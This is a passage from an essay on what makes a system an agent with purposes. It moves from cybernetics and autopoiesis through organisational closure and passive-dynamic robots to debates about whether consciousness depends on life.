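This objection also applies to both definitions, since neither covers why reaching a goal should matter to the system. The omission begins with the first question on the 1943 tree, which is whether an object supplies its own energy, regardless of how it got that energy. A cat's food and a torpedo's fuel are alike by this test, even though the cat has to hunt while a crew fills the torpedo's tank. Some of the food also becomes part of the cat, whereas the fuel leaves the torpedo as exhaust.

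In the late 1930s, the biochemist Rudolf Schoenheimer and his colleagues measured this renewal by feeding adult rats an amino acid that contained a heavy form of nitrogen. Within a few days, much of the heavy nitrogen was in the proteins of the rats' tissues, although their weight hadn't changed, so the rats must have been continually replacing their own protein. An experimenter can therefore test for self-renewal without relying on anyone's sense of what is alive, but only by examining the tissue.

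Ashby's essential variables cover the needs of animals, which die if these variables leave their limits, but the variables in his homeostat don't correspond to any need. Ashby chose the angle at which the homeostat's switches began to move, and a magnet that went past that angle did the machine no harm.

### From self-production to adaptivity

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of renewal autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components it needs to continue, including its own boundary. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules together.

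Maturana and Varela at first described living systems as purposeless, even though these systems produce themselves, and treated talk of purpose as part of the observer's description. Varela later read Jonas, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own. Their argument shaped enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how an organism's own activity makes some things matter to it. *Living systems* compares the enactive and autopoietic approaches, whose proponents still disagree about whether biologists should use the language of purpose.

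In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) found a gap in the argument from self-production (autopoiesis) to purpose. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so a starving cell is just as autopoietic as a well-fed one. Autopoiesis alone therefore can't explain why more sugar is better for a bacterium than less. Di Paolo added the condition of adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell, at least when it is near the limits of its survival, whether it is moving towards or away from them, and if it is moving towards them, it acts to turn back before it reaches them.

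Suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches 0. One cell has 30 units and is losing 3 a minute, while another has 10 units and is gaining 2 a minute. Both are equally autopoietic, and the second is closer to the limit, but only the first is in danger, because it will die in ten minutes if nothing changes. If it is adaptive, it responds to the fact that its store is falling, perhaps by swimming to a place where it takes in 5 more units a minute, so that its store grows by 2 a minute instead.

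Unlike an adaptive system, the homeostat changes its settings only after a variable has crossed the limit, which would be too late if crossing it meant death.

### What makes something an agent?

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) built these ideas into a definition with three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of what happens between them, and regulate this activity by its own norms. Abel and colleagues later argued that these conditions depend on an observer's choices.

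Barandiaran and colleagues object that letting the observer decide where an object ends, as the 1943 essay does, starts a regress, because something would then have to settle where the observer ends. They take the point from Jonas, who said that a machine gets its identity from us while an organism has its own. The regress is a problem for a theory of what makes anything an individual, but it doesn't stop someone studying a thermostat from deciding whether to include the furnace.

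The condition about activity improves on the 1943 energy test, which classes a gliding bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, so the source of the energy is a poor guide to who is acting. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble distinguishing a man who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity dominates both movements and the two men move in almost the same way once they are in the air.

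They therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other. Then

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E),

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E).

These two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The asymmetry is in a third,

Δp = H_T(S),

in which p is some of the conditions in Q, and T is a limited period of time. The agent's state changes p, so it changes the terms on which the world acts on it. For the diver, p includes whether he is standing on the cliff. For the bird, it includes the angle of its wings, which determines how much the same wind lifts it.

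A thermostat also changes the terms of its interaction with a room when it switches on the furnace, so this condition is not enough without the other two. The next table lists the five cases that Barandiaran and colleagues judge, with the 1943 questions applied to each in the last column.

| Case | Distinguishes itself? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? | Place on the 1943 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
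| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No | Not purposeful |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell | No | Passive |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Active but purposeless |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No | Passive |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Purposeful, with feedback |

If we take "purposeful" to mean "agent", the 1943 tree gives the same classification in every row, although it leaves out needs. The two schemes differ on the gliding bird, which the tree excludes, and on torpedoes and thermostats, which it includes. Leaving out needs therefore matters mainly when we compare organisms with machines.

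Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so, and they don't restrict it to living things. They also think observers have to examine how a system is organised, because judgements based on behaviour alone are much less secure.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells to human beings and holds that goals take the place of equilibria in such systems. A cell in equilibrium with its surroundings, for example, is dead. This offers another way to exclude the marble, which stays in equilibrium at the bottom of its bowl without doing anything.

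Some of an animal's goals are harder to connect with self-maintenance. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn isn't helping itself survive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms from other self-sustaining patterns, including psychological and cultural ones, but these fit a person's habits better than a salmon's spawning run. Nahas argues that theories of this type describe the physical basis of purpose but in doing so recognise too few purposes. He proposes that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together across its life cycle. Spawning belongs to a salmon's way of life even though it ends the salmon's life. An observer would then need to know which activities belong to a way of life, and a record of a single act won't show that.

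### Can a causal loop explain need?

Jonas thought that no causal loop could explain need. Sachs thinks this is true of the loops of the 1940s but not of all loops. Sachs relies on the organisational approach, which Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and other theorists of biology have developed.

In this approach, a constraint is a structure that limits what a flow of matter or energy can do, as a pipe limits where water can go. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on another member of the set and helps maintain another. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the membrane. A torpedo's casing protects the mechanism that moves its rudder, but nothing in the torpedo makes the casing. A candle flame is an intermediate case, because it melts the wax that feeds it but doesn't make the wick or find more wax.

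Even with closure, the cell must take in energy and materials and get rid of heat and waste. Sachs uses this combination of closure and dependence to explain Jonas's "needful freedom". The cell is free to the extent that its closed constraints protect it from changes outside, and needful because it can maintain them only with supplies from outside. The loop in a cell makes the cell's structure, whereas the signal in a cybernetic loop travels round a structure that is already there.

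This account meets Jonas's demand for a real difference between an organism and a missile, and biologists can investigate the difference by finding out which parts produce which others. It is less clear that the account explains purpose. Sachs notes that theorists haven't fully explained how further constraints turn a self-organising thing like a flame into a self-determining one. He also admits that the approach may only identify the kind of causation on which purpose depends, without showing how purpose arises from it.

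Jonas also argued that only living things can recognise life. He imagined that an observer who knew every physical law and the position of every particle would see a cat as a temporary arrangement of atoms, with nothing to mark it out as one thing with interests. He thought we know better because we are living bodies ourselves. Sachs advises scientists not to rely on this argument, and cites the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, who think it projects human experience onto all of life. The argument also seems unnecessary for picking out organisms if closure is detectable, because the imagined observer could work out that some of the cat's parts produce others, as a biologist does.

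Bedau reaches a conclusion close to Jonas's without making metabolism essential. He argues that cybernetic definitions fail because they are meant to be purely descriptive and value-free. But if an outcome only has to be valuable to someone, the torpedo has a goal, because its hits benefit a navy. Bedau's appeal to value therefore supports Jonas only if the outcome must benefit the system itself. In terms of closure, an outcome could count as benefiting a system if it helps maintain the system's constraints. Bedau would probably object that this is still only a description and does not explain why continuing to exist is good.

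### Machines with something to lose

If need is what machines lack, engineers could try to build machines that have needs. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had already done something like this when Jonas wrote. His wheeled "tortoises" of the late 1940s steered by light, and when their batteries ran low they headed for a lit hutch where they could recharge. But the tortoises never replaced their own worn gears, and one that failed to reach the hutch stopped without falling apart, so Walter could start it again a month later.

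More recent proposals aim to make failure more harmful to the machine. Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022), in *Mind the matter*, describe Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's suggestion that engineers, who usually try to make robots tougher, should instead build them from soft, fragile materials and require them to keep their bodies within narrow limits. Damage would then affect everything a robot did, and it would have to weigh each action against the risk to itself.

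Vulnerability alone doesn't meet Jonas's objection, since a wine glass is vulnerable too. A robot that monitored its skin and avoided thorns wouldn't meet it either, because a designer would still have chosen its limits. A robot would meet the objection if it rebuilt its own parts, so that its limits followed from what it needed to go on existing. Such a robot would have a closed set of constraints, and Jonas couldn't reject it just because people had made the first one, since children have needs even though their parents made them.

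*Wetware network-based AI* (Damiano, Fleres and colleagues, 2026) proposes making simple agents from networks of chemical reactions that maintain themselves, using ingredients that were never alive. Xenobots, by contrast, are small moving structures that biologists assemble from frog cells, which already have their own metabolism and evolutionary history. The paper offers a framework for future experiments and doesn't claim to have made a chemical agent. If someone makes one, it will test Jonas's argument better than any torpedo, because it will be an artefact that has to act in order to exist.

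### Walking without a controller

An observer who ignores the body can also mistakenly attribute to a controller behaviour that the body produces. In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine that walked down a gentle slope on straight legs. It had no motor, sensor or controller. Gravity supplied the energy, and each leg swung forward like a pendulum.

McGeer explained its steadiness with a simpler device, a wheel that has spokes but no rim. Suppose that it has eight spokes and that nearly all its weight is at the hub. Each time it rolls on to a new spoke, the impact takes away half of its energy of motion. The slope adds a fixed amount, G, at each step. If E is the energy just after one landing, the energy after the next is

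½(E + G).

The wheel keeps a steady pace when E equals G. If someone pushes it so that E is 10 units too high, the excess falls to 5 after the next landing, then 2.5, then 1.25. The steering machine that turned halfway back at every step had the same sequence of errors, but the wheel doesn't measure anything. As long as it moves fast enough to get over each spoke, the impacts correct its pace.

The 1943 tree easily classifies the wheel and McGeer's machine on a slope as passive, like a thrown stone. Robots that walk on level ground are more difficult. In 2005, Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described walking robots that used McGeer's principle, with small motors to replace the slope. One of them used about as much energy as a person does, relative to its weight and the distance it walked. They estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, whose motors controlled its joints throughout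 each step, used about sixteen times as much. Both robots supply their own energy and walk upright, so an observer who recorded only their steps could easily conclude that they were controlled in similar ways.

The same point applies to animals. David Beal and colleagues reported in 2006 that a freshly killed trout could move upstream in the wake of an obstacle, because the swirling water bent its flexible body in the way that propels a swimming fish. A live trout holding its place behind a rock may therefore need to do much less than its movements suggest.

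Powers's test can expose some of these mistakes. The rimless wheel resists a push, but it has no sensor for an experimenter to block. An experimenter could also compare a live trout's muscle activity in the wake and in smooth water. Both tests need some knowledge of the body.

Damiano and colleagues mention passive dynamics among the early strategies of embodied robotics, together with "morphological computation", which means using a body's shape and materials to do work that a program would otherwise have to do. Applying the word "computation" to the rimless wheel stretches it, because the wheel settles into its pace much as a marble settles in a bowl, and we should probably then say that the marble computes too. Whether or not we use the word, how much control an act requires depends on the body that performs it, so an observer can't infer the amount of control from the act alone.

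### How much detail belongs in a function?

Functionalists consider a system's organisation, so they can distinguish the two walking robots by their controllers. But they have usually treated the body as hardware. Harrison and colleagues quote Putnam's remark that "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". Putnam meant suitably organised cheese, but Harrison and colleagues reply that few materials could be organised in that way.

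The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes coarse-grained from fine-grained functions. On a coarse description, a system has learned if its responses change in the right way after experience, and he accepts that a robot can learn and perceive in this sense. A fine-grained description includes much more of how the system does this. In a living cell, the processes that handle information are also part of the metabolism that keeps the cell alive. They take place at a tiny scale, where molecules are in constant random motion, and cells have to work with that motion.

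Two thermostats can illustrate the difference. In one, a chip reads a sensor and uses a relay to switch the furnace on. In the other, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools until it touches a contact, which turns the furnace on. They do the same thing on a coarse description, but a finer one shows that the chip stores a number that stands for the temperature and could send it to a display or a second furnace. The strip can't do this without extra parts, because its bending both measures the temperature and closes the switch.

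This is still a kind of functionalism, because another material could in principle carry out the same fine-grained functions. Harrison and colleagues combine it with a proposal by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks that different structures can realise the same biological function even if living, metabolising cells are crucial to how nervous systems work. They treat life as a form of organisation that doesn't have to be based on carbon. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro are more sceptical about multiple realisation, arguing that many supposed examples differ only superficially and share the same mechanism.

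It has long been difficult to decide how detailed a functional description should be. Ned Block argued that functionalism is either too liberal or too chauvinistic. Under a very coarse description, things without minds count as having them, as Putnam himself came to argue. A description with enough physical detail to prevent this may exclude creatures that think but have different bodies. Fine-grained functionalism is more prone to the second problem, since a description that included every chemical step in a neuron would apply only to neurons.

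We can sometimes decide how much detail to include by asking what we want to explain. To predict whether a cat will catch a mouse, we need to know its speed and its steering rule, but not the chemistry of its muscles. To predict how much energy a walking robot will use, we need to know the weight and length of its legs. This approach doesn't help when people disagree about what needs explaining, and they disagree most about experience.

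### Rank and experience

The schemes so far rank systems by how well they predict, learn or control, which doesn't show whether those systems have experiences. For example, a chess program can look much further ahead than a cat, but the cat is more likely to feel hungry.

Cases of brain damage show that a person may be less aware than their behaviour suggests, or more. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain and was, as far as he knew, completely blind. He walked down a corridor and avoided every obstacle without being aware of it. On the 1943 tree, his steering ranks as high as a sighted person's. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a woman who had shown no sign of awareness since a car accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and later walking through her house. Her brain activity changed as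 it does in healthy people who follow those instructions. Her outward behaviour ranked very low, but she was probably conscious.

Both cases are limited evidence. The man was conscious of many other things, and he may have had some faint experience he couldn't report. Owen had to rely on what healthy people's brains do when they report imagining tennis. Even so, nobody could have discovered either dissociation by ranking the patients' movements.

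The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that people expect consciousness to come with intelligence mainly because the two go together in humans. He also questions the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The same program can run on different computers, but in Seth's view a brain has no clean division between what it does and what it is made of, because neurons also have to keep themselves alive and their activity changes their structure.

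Seth also makes a positive proposal, which resembles Jonas's. The brain constantly predicts the body's state in order to regulate it, and Seth suggests that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions. If so, experience may depend on metabolism and self-production. If it does, a computer simulation of the process wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth presents this position as plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it.

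Functionalists can answer that experience may be more like calculation than like a storm, since simulating a calculation carries it out, whereas simulating a storm makes nothing wet. They can also point out that bacteria and grass have metabolisms, so life isn't enough for experience unless these are conscious too. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but this doesn't show that life is necessary, because those creatures also have nervous systems that learn and predict.

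The best-known argument on the functionalist side dates from 1995, when David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to signals in the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and he goes on saying that he sees bright red. If silicon can't support experience, his experience must either fade while he sincerely insists that it hasn't, or vanish when a single neuron is replaced. Chalmers found both unlikely and concluded that the experience would stay.

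Seth replies that such a replacement may be impossible. A neuron's responses depend on its chemistry and on its need to clear its own waste, so a part that matched it in every respect might have to be another living cell. The dispute then depends on how much of the neuron the silicon part has to copy. If it has to copy only the signals, Chalmers's story is easy to imagine, but Seth can say that the copy leaves out what matters. Seth and a fine-grained functionalist might accept the same replacement if it also had to copy the metabolism. Watching the patient wouldn't settle which level of detail is right, because in Chalmers's story he behaves the same way whether or not his experience fades.
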